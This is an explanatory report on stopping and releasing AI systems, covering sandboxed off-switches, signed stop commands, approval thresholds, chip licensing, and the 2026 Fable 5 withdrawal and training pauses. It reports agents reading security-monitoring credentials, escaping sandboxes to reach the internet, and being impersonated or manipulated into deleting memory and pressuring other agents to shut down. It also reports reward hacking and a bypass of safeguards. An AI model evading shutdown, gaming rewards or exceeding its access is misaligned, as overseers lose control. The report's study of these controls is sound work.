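The design places one sandbox, an isolated computing environment, inside another. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, with the off-switch just outside it, and the outer sandbox is as strong as possible. Every dangerous ability should make the switch easy to reach. For example, a single visit to a particular website could trigger shutdown, so a system that gained unrestricted internet access could shut itself down at once. This would work even if the operators hadn't noticed the danger, or had noticed it but didn't want to give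 up the system's services.

Conitzer shows informally that developers would never create a dangerous system under four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger.
- That system escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

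Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and warns against false confidence. The third assumption again relies on the system to pursue the goal its designers intended, without first changing its surroundings to make the shutdown more certain. The fourth relies on people, who might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. The switch might also be activated when it shouldn't be, because a system that people have come to depend on might one day find a way to reach it.

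### Cooperation backed by enforcement

Each proposal assumes something about the AI system's internal workings, such as how it learns, what it believes or how it ranks its goals. An operator can hardly check such assumptions in a large language model, but can check whether a gateway blocks a payment.

Even a fully obedient system can fail to stop, for example if the command gets lost or the harness freezes. *Human Control* (2023) therefore treats the system's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown itself, which includes shutting down any sub-agents.

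Suppose a stop request fails 2% of the time for such ordinary reasons. When it does, the operator uses an external mechanism that fails in 0.44% of attempts, like the single channel tested once a year in the earlier calculation.

| Share of requests the system resists | Missed stops with a request alone | Missed stops with the external mechanism as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.009% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 0.05% |
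| All | 100% | 0.44% |

The external mechanism prevents more than 99% of the remaining failures in every row, including the one in which the system never resists. The case for having it therefore doesn't depend on how often the system resists. But the calculation assumes that the request and the external mechanism fail independently and that the AI system can't interfere with the mechanism. Nobody should take the second assumption for granted after OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring in July. The external mechanism needs more protection the more likely and able a system is to interfere with it.

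Cooperation is still useful because it can make a stop cleaner. The agent that was moving customer records could get two minutes' notice to finish switching customers over and save its progress. The external mechanism would then cut its access whether or not it was ready. Orseau and Armstrong leave such announced interruptions as an open problem, since the system should prepare for them and not resist them.

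The accountant should block the gateway before asking the invoice agent for a list of unfinished payments. The list may save time, but someone still has to compare it with the bank's records.

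## Who may trigger the mechanism, and how is it protected from misuse?

Restricting who may stop a system makes misuse harder, but it also raises the chance that the system won't be stopped when it should be. How strict the restrictions should be depends partly on who is likely to be nearby when something goes wrong.

### Open buttons and qualified operators

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because people can see the danger and recognise it without training. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons until 1989 because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's transit authority reminded riders to use the buttons after the fatal accident at Davis station in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped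 a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. One rescue can't prove that the reminders worked, but telling riders about the button is easy.

London's railway byelaws discourage pranks with fines for anyone who activates an emergency system without reasonable cause. But Perez notes that when everyone present can press a button, it may be impossible to find out who did. Software can require a login, which identifies the person but also excludes everyone without an account. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account. The child could use a switch on the wall instead.

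A process plant needs tighter rules on who may shut it down, because an abrupt shutdown can itself release toxic gas. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. The worker who first sees the hazard may have only the right to refuse dangerous work. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

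This arrangement would also suit AI systems, since the people who first notice a problem are often customers or outside companies, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. They need a channel that reaches someone with authority within the time budget. If the system has a safe state that does almost no harm, such as a lower spending limit, a credible outside report could trigger it automatically while staff decide whether to do more.

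### What can go wrong

| Threat | Example | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prank or mistake | An engineer stops the wrong service | Clear labels, a cover over the button, narrow stops |
| Outsider | A thief uses a stolen password to halt a hospital's AI service | Strong login, separate network |
| Insider | A dismissed employee shuts everything down before leaving | Limited rights, second approval, prompt removal of access |
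| Forged or repeated command | An attacker resends an old release order | Signatures, serial numbers, expiry |
| Extortion | Criminals stop a system and demand money to release it | Separately stored release keys, manual fallback |
| Sabotage | Malware keeps the mechanism from acting | Independent second channel, regular tests |
| Abuse by a vendor or government | A supplier disables a customer's system during a price dispute | Divided authority, fixed rules, alternative suppliers |

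Most of these threats cause a needless stop, which people notice at once, but sabotage can remain hidden until someone needs the mechanism. Forged release orders are also dangerous, because staff may believe a system is still paused when it has resumed work.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, the attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

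The controllers were Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric. The attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation that staff used to program them. Each controller had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed it. When the attackers tried to install their code, a check between the controller's redundant processors failed. The controller treated this as an internal fault and shut the process down.

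Someone who controls a plant's safety controllers can stop production at will. They can also disable the protection while production continues, leaving the plant with no automatic shutdown if the pressure rises too far. The redundant processors exposed the attack because the attackers' code contained an error, but they had not been designed to resist an intruder. They all took their program from the same workstation, so malicious code without the error could have changed them all together.

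Schneider Electric advised its customers to keep safety controllers on an isolated network and in locked cabinets, and to turn the key to the programming position only while programming. The key is a strong defence because no remote attacker can turn it, and it costs almost nothing, but it works only if staff turn it back after each use.

An AI operator could protect its stop mechanism in the same way. For example, changing the rules of the wholesaler's payment gateway might require someone to be physically present, while payments could still be blocked from anywhere.

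### A stop order from an impostor

The people behind Triton had to write code for a specialised controller, but an AI agent that takes orders in ordinary language may be much easier to mislead.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several agents email accounts and access to files and the chat platform Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to make them misbehave. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and messaged the agent in the channel where the two had already been talking. The agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate.

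The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It responded to an order to shut down the system, but the published account is inconsistent about whether it completed the shutdown or only began preparing for it. It also deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

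Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email needs another way to verify those. It would be better for ordinary software outside the agent to verify stop orders, since a familiar name or tone can't affect its checks.

Another researcher stopped an agent without authorisation or a false identity, but the stop didn't last. The agent had published the researcher's name without permission, and the researcher rejected each apology and demanded more until the agent agreed to leave the server. It then refused to help uninvolved users. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. The owner ended the episode with a single message telling it to stay.

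In a third case, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a "security test day" on which the agent was supposed to make other agents shut down, and the agent sent one of them a manipulative email. The email came from the agent's real account, so checking the sender's identity would not have exposed the manipulation. The receiving agent would also have needed a rule that other agents may not order it to stop.

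These cases show that an agent can be too willing to stop, a problem the theoretical work on shutdown largely doesn't address. Researchers found them while looking for weaknesses, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

### Signed commands

A digital signature lets a device check that a command comes from an authorised controller. The controller keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the command. The device uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact text. Changing one word of the command makes the signature invalid. The public key can't produce new signatures, so someone who copies it from the device can't use it to forge commands.

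To block the invoice agent's payments, the accountant's computer could send the payment gateway a signed command with these parts:

- the target (all payments by the invoice agent);
- the required state (reject new payments);
- the person who issued the command;
- a serial number;
- the time of issue and the time after which the gateway must not accept the command.

The serial number prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again. Suppose the company blocks the agent on Monday, releases it on Tuesday and blocks it again on Thursday. An attacker who recorded Tuesday's release command could resend it after Thursday's block, and its signature would still be valid. A gateway that stores the highest serial number it has accepted would reject the old command, because Thursday's block had a higher number.

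An expiry time protects against an attacker who intercepts a command and holds it back to deliver later. The gateway has never seen that command's serial number, so only the expiry time shows that the command is too old. The expiry time must limit when the gateway can accept the command, not how long the resulting block lasts. Otherwise, the gateway would lift the block by itself when the command expired.

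Another protection against replay is a nonce, a random number that the device uses only once. The device sends it to the controller, which has to include it in the signed command. This method needs no accurate clock, but it needs a working two-way connection, which may be missing in an emergency, so nonces suit release orders, which can usually wait, better than stop orders.

The designer must also decide what the gateway does when it cannot check a command's signature, perhaps because its clock is wrong. Refusing the command may let a real emergency continue, but accepting it would let anyone on the network stop payments. A physical switch in a locked room avoids this problem because the lock controls who can reach it, and the switch works even if all the signing keys are lost.

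A valid signature shows only that someone used the right key. If an accountant's key is used for fraud, for example, the accountant may have left a computer unlocked or may be committing the fraud.

### Limiting what each person can do

A separate network for stop commands prevents an intruder on the office network from reaching the mechanism. It can also keep working when the main network is overloaded. But an engineer at home may not be able to connect to it at 3 a.m., so the operator needs either staff on site or a well-protected remote connection.

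Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the rights that its task requires. This works best if stops differ in scope. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. An operator could let every support worker halt a session but only a few senior staff halt the whole account. Someone who stole a support worker's password could then do much less damage. By Salesforce's own account, the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

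The right to release an AI agent from its safe state should be more restricted than the right to stop it. Staff can correct an unjustified pause, but a wrongly released agent may do irreversible harm. A monitoring program might therefore have the right to pause an agent but not to restart it. Storing the release keys separately also weakens extortion, because criminals who can only stop the system can't prevent staff from restarting it.

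People sometimes need access rights that they don't normally have. In hospitals, a doctor can "break the glass" to open a restricted patient record in an emergency, and someone later reviews whether this was justified. An AI operator could likewise let any engineer on duty pause a system, with an immediate notice to colleagues and a review the next day. The reviewer should judge whether the engineer had reasonable grounds, even if the alarm turned out to be false. If engineers expect punishment for every false alarm, they will hesitate as the riders at Davis station did. A review doesn't deter an outsider with a stolen login, so emergency access should cover only stops that staff can quickly reverse.

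The reviewer needs records that the person under review can't secretly change. A tamper-evident log makes misuse much harder to hide, though it can't prevent it. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short number computed from that entry's entire text. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder with full control could recompute all later entries, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to another organisation so that anyone can check the log against it.

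### How many people must agree?

An operator can require several people to approve a stop. This protects against a single thief or disgruntled employee, but the mechanism fails if too few people answer in time.

Suppose five people hold keys. In an emergency, each can respond in time with probability 0.9. Over a year, each key has a probability of 0.01 of falling into the hands of someone who would misuse it. If these events are independent, the probability that at least *k* of *n* people respond is

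P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where *p* is 0.9 and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With *p* = 0.01, the same formula gives the probability that an attacker gets at least *k* keys.

| Approvals needed | A real stop gets enough approvals | An attacker gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
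| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.000005% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00000001% |

Requiring a second approval cuts misuse by a factor of 50 and barely reduces availability. Requiring a third cuts misuse by another factor of 100, but missed stops rise from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 117. Requiring all five would be unreasonable for an emergency stop, because it would fail four times in ten.

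The best number of approvals depends on how much harm a missed stop does compared with a needless one. Suppose there is one real emergency a year, and one needless stop each time an attacker gets enough keys. Of one, two or three approvals, one is then best if a missed stop does more than about 107 times as much harm as a needless one. Three are best if a needless stop does more than about 8 times as much harm as a missed one. Otherwise, two are best. A laboratory that can restart an experiment the next morning should probably let one person stop it. For a hospital's AI service, where both errors can injure patients, two approvals look better.

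The operator can also require a different number of keyholders for each action. One person could pause the system, two could shut it down, and three could release it. The 99.1% availability is good enough for a release, because the keyholders can usually try again an hour later.

Independence is the weakest assumption here. If all five keyholders use the same phone network, one failure can make them all unreachable. With a 1% chance of such a failure during an emergency, the two-approval system misses about 1.05% of real stops instead of 0.05%. Adding a sixth keyholder on the same network would hardly help.

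Shared weaknesses also help attackers. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a single breach exposes all five keys, perhaps because the keyholders store them with the same password service. If a stop requires three approvals, this raises the probability of misuse from 0.001% to about 0.1%. Keyholders should therefore have different employers, locations and equipment. Even without a breach, a convincing fake alarm might persuade three honest keyholders to approve a stop, particularly if the second and third assume that the first has checked it.

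### Off-switches built into chips

The most far-reaching proposals build the mechanism into the processors that run AI. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which it compared to an operating licence. CNAS noted that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against determined attackers, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

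Researchers call this approach offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the method as a pause button that governments could use to halt the development of large AI models even after the chips have been sold. It also names forged licences as an important risk.

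The earliest version could rely on the security features of existing chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimates that manufacturers could add licensing within a year to chips that check their firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the chip), block a return to older versions of it, and have secure memory that survives a loss of power. Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three features. An attacker with expensive equipment might defeat the protection on one chip but would find it difficult to do so reliably on thousands.

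Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces this single barrier with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. The blocks work as follows:

1. A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on.
2. It generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes on to an authoriser.
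3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working, and the chip's results become useless.

The licences act as a heartbeat, which suits smuggled chips that may be in an unknown place without an internet connection. A 128-bit nonce makes it practically impossible to reuse an old licence, because even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵.

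Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of a chip like the H100. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie envisions this attacker as a secret project with a billion dollars that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The design is still a proposal, and the paper reports no test on a manufactured chip.

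All these blocks can still depend on the same authoriser. Anyone who steals its private key can issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroys every copy of the key can permanently disable the chips. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. Petrie proposes backups in several places, approval by several independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft can affect only a limited number of them.

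The length of a licence is also a compromise, because a longer licence lets a chip survive a longer network failure but delays a shutdown. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or even carry licences to the data centre on a storage device. A licence for three days of full use, renewed daily, would let a chip survive a two-day network failure. But the chip could keep running for up to three days after the authoriser decides to stop it, whereas OpenAI's Control Room needs 35 seconds. Chip licences could therefore prevent a stolen or forbidden data centre from running for months, but they would be much too slow to stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

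A power cut would also reset every allowance to zero. After a large blackout, when communications might be poor, data centres would need new licences before any of their chips could work. A hospital that relied on those chips would need an exemption or a fallback.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed a way to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely. In August, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function and argued that they never should.

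Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes three main arguments against building kill switches into chips. A switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It would undermine trust in American technology. It would also take control away from the owner, as if a car dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

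The company supports the first argument with the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

Nvidia is right that a switch shared by millions of chips would be an extraordinary target for attackers. In Petrie's design, the authoriser's keys are the greatest danger, and requiring several approvals reduces that danger but can't remove it. Some of the objection applies only to secret functions, and the licensing proposals are public, so outside experts could examine them. The argument about owners is harder to answer, because licensing is meant to work against an owner who doesn't consent, and no technical improvement can put that owner in control. Whether that is acceptable depends on who issues the licences and under what rules, which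 Petrie explicitly leaves open.

Foreign buyers have particular reason to worry, because a government that could refuse licences to protect public safety could also refuse them in a trade dispute. Having keyholders in several countries would make this harder, but a government may be unwilling to share control over chips made by its own companies.

The best-known reply to Nvidia, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supports a US bill meant to detect smuggled chips and agrees that chips should not contain kill switches. The group, which campaigns for AI safety laws, prefers to check where a chip is by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a server at a known location. No signal is faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres from the server. Smugglers can delay the response to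 make a chip seem farther away, but they can't make it seem closer.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, needs only a software update and can't affect the chip's work or reveal its data. These are good responses to the charge that location checks are a new Clipper Chip, but they don't address Nvidia's case against off-switches, because a chip that fails the check keeps running.

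The group also says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under that clause, a manufacturer could still choose to build a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by another Washington think tank, reads the draft more broadly, as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. It adds that the draft postpones intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

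### Where the legislation stands

Before the bill was introduced in May 2025, Representative Bill Foster also wanted it to prevent smuggled chips from starting up, according to a Reuters report cited by Lilly in *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. The bill came to focus on location instead, and exporters could meet its requirements with on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026).

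A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The same month, the semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, objected that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

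On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. This weakens the claim that tracking isn't feasible, although a tool designed for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

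Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

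Even if the bill becomes law, American officials who discover a smuggled chip will have no way to switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. That bill would bring the CNAS proposal before Congress, along with the questions of who holds the keys and how quickly a wrongly blocked hospital could get a new licence.

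## When and how may the system be released?

A stop has to hold until someone deliberately lifts it, because stopping the system usually doesn't remove the cause of the trouble. Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop on a packing machine and reaches inside to clear a jam. If the stop ended by itself after a minute, the machine could crush the worker's arm.

### Reset and restart

The same accident could happen if resetting the button restarted the machine. On a 30-metre machine, a colleague who resets the button at one end may not see the worker at the other. ISO 13850 therefore separates resetting from restarting, so that whoever presses the start button can first look along the machine and call out a warning.

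Software can break this rule by accident, as it did when OpenAI's circuit breaker returned to normal and all the queued changes ran at once. An operator can avoid this with two commands. The first lifts the block but leaves the queue closed and the agent off. Staff then discard outdated items from the queue and start the agent with the second command.

A system that stopped because it no longer received heartbeat messages should also stay off when the messages return, since the lost connection may have been part of the fault. If brief network failures force staff to reset the system several times a week, the staff will be tempted to automate the reset, but making the heartbeat timer slightly longer is usually safer.

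### Before the restart

Operators have little legal guidance on what to do between stopping a system and restarting it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully sets out what an operator must preserve or when operation may resume.

Staff should save the evidence before repairing or restarting the system, because repairs and restarts overwrite it. Shutting down a program erases its working memory, so staff should copy that memory after blocking the agent's actions but before ending its processes. They also need the logs, the settings and permissions in force at the time, and the exact versions of the harness and the model. A company that runs its own model can keep a copy of the weights, but a customer of a hosted model has to ask the provider to keep that version, because a newer version may not reproduce the fault. Staff should store all copies where the agent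 can't reach them.

Customers' conversations with a model are harder to keep because they are private. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days to investigate ways around its safeguards, although this causes real difficulties with customers. Thirty days would still be too short for a case like the Australian medical portal, where OpenAI discovered its agent's intrusion after 54 days.

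Staff then have to find the cause and everything the incident left behind. Lu recommends restarting only from a checked configuration, after a review of any saved state that the system will use again. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, once the accountant has stopped it and cancelled the leftover tasks, the remaining steps might be:

1. Find the cause. A fraudster sent the agent new bank details in the names of three suppliers, and the agent accepted them without a check.
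2. Clean the saved state. The forged details are still in the agent's memory, so it would pay the fraudster again after a restart. Staff restore the details from a backup older than the first forged email and look for other changes, such as a raised payment limit.
3. Repair the damage. Staff recover what they can through the bank and pay the real suppliers.
4. Fix the cause and test the fix. The payment gateway now rejects new bank details until someone has phoned the supplier. Staff replay the forged emails to a copy of the agent that has no access to the bank.
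5. Restart with limited access. For the first week, the agent only prepares payments, and a person sends them.
6. Watch, then widen. If the week goes well, the agent may pay invoices of up to £500 by itself, and larger ones later.

A week without trouble is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fault causes trouble once in 10,000 payments, the agent has about a 90% chance of making 1,000 payments without trouble. Staff would have to watch about 30,000 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Each stage should therefore also limit how much money a single failure can cost.

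OpenAI has used replays like those in step 4. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model for long tasks from internal use after failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then replayed a small set of these cases with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such a test covers only known failures, and here OpenAI also judged the results itself.

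If the fault is in the model, fixing it can mean discarding some of the training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training of its model Mythos Preview because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company returned to a version saved before the model learned this behaviour, and changed the training environments, which could otherwise have taught it the same behaviour again.

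### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

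Amazon told the government on the evening of June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic give these details of the next day, in Eastern time:

- Early in the day, officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m., the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a source at the company, and provides no details.
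- At 5:21 p.m., the written order arrives.
- By about 10 p.m., users have lost access.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not literally demand a shutdown, but everyone lost access to both models because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

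The legal site Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis. Nolan (2026) lists the reasons reported in the press: Amazon's warning, concerns about unauthorised Chinese access and fears of cyberattacks. An official told Axios that other models did not pose such a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Someone familiar with the government's thinking added that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access itself.

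Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that new releases would essentially stop if every company had to recall a model over such a finding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

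The government had reason to be concerned, since only the safeguards keep Mythos's abilities from the public, and a bypass can be a warning even if its first use is harmless. But the order, whose scope came from export law, was poorly suited to that concern because a bypass works just as well for an American as for a foreigner. Fable 5 already passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and extending this to more coding requests would have matched the hazard more closely.

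While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so Fable 5 came back more restricted than it had been before. The models returned in stages:

- On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners in the United States.
- On June 30, it withdrew the controls on both models.
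- On July 1, Fable 5 became available worldwide again, though not yet through every cloud company.

The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense, because the government could approve its few users one by one.

The criteria for the return are much less clear than its dates. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Anthropic says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, their strength doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and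 address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. All three concern future conduct rather than a test the models had to pass. The department may also reimpose the controls.

Stopping Fable required less agreement than releasing it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review preceded the order and that none was required. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable's return. That difference suits an emergency, but the order should then have included a date for its own review.

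Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale to rate how severe bypasses are. The draft grades a bypass by how much capability it unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, developers could decide in advance which findings justify withdrawing a system and when it may be released again.

### The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

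Nobody ordered the training pauses of summer 2026, so the companies themselves chose what to stop and when to resume.

| | OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, after September 20 | Anthropic, after the incidents it disclosed on July 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company halted | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks |
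| What it required before resuming | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour | Repair of the flaws found in an attack exercise; better monitoring and shutdown | Real-time monitoring; more secure test environments; rules for outside testers |
| What has resumed | Workloads one at a time; the largest run on August 28; some small runs were still on hold on September 1 | Training and internal use, on October 1 | Tests and most training by August 31; some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor |

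OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new, more secure environments first. This order makes sense for a partial release because the research may help make the rest safe.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Twenty-three days later, an agent in a training run, possibly a different one, reached the outside chatbot, so the new requirements had not closed every route to the internet.

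During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training. Such a break-out attempt is a much better release test than a review of documents. But OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". Routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice too late, may therefore remain.

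One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February but had not released a new version. Release criteria should therefore require that a repair is running on the affected machines, not just that it has been written.

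Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April. It flagged over 10% of the environments it was using, reinstated them only after repair, and required each repaired one to pass a new certification. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for too long. That spring's security work also largely missed tests run by outside companies, where the incidents disclosed in July happened. Most of the teams assigned to this work met Anthropic's strict exit criteria by early summer, but such criteria can't reveal problems in areas they don't cover.

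### Too early or too late

A company that pauses its own system loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, while others may bear the harm from a faulty restart, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing a few weeks before the June order, with a valuation above $900 billion. Long pauses also do harm. When Fable 5 went offline, Axios reports, developers' automated work stopped halfway, and companies rushed to replace the model with rivals, including cheaper Chinese ones.

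Let *d* be the harm for each day that the system stays off and *H* the harm if it returns with the fault still present. Suppose that the chance of this is 20% at first and that every three days of investigation halve it. The expected harm from a pause of *t* days is then

*d* × *t* + *H* × 0.2 × (1/2)^(*t*/3)

The first term grows with a longer pause and the second shrinks. With *d* = 1 and *H* = 1,000, their sum is lowest after about 17 days. The result changes if whoever decides ignores part of the harm:

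| Who decides | *d* | *H* | Pause that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | 1 | 1,000 | 17 days |
| A company that counts a tenth of the harm from a faulty restart | 1 | 100 | 7 days |
| An authority that counts a tenth of the harm from the outage | 0.1 | 1,000 | 27 days |

If a service without a fallback has a *d* of, say, 10 and *H* is 1,000, it should return after about 7 days. A fallback that lowers *d* to 1 would justify another 10 days of investigation, and so make it easier to resist pressure to resume early.

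In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly, and an investigation can stop reducing the chance of a remaining fault. A longer pause then only adds harm, and the operator has to choose between releasing a more restricted version and withdrawing the system permanently. A staged return avoids much of this problem, because the users who most need the system can have it back while the operator is still investigating. The hospital might get its model back a week before everyone else, with staff checking each answer.

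### What an outsider could check

| Release criterion | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the reported bypass | Yes, by trying the technique on the public model |
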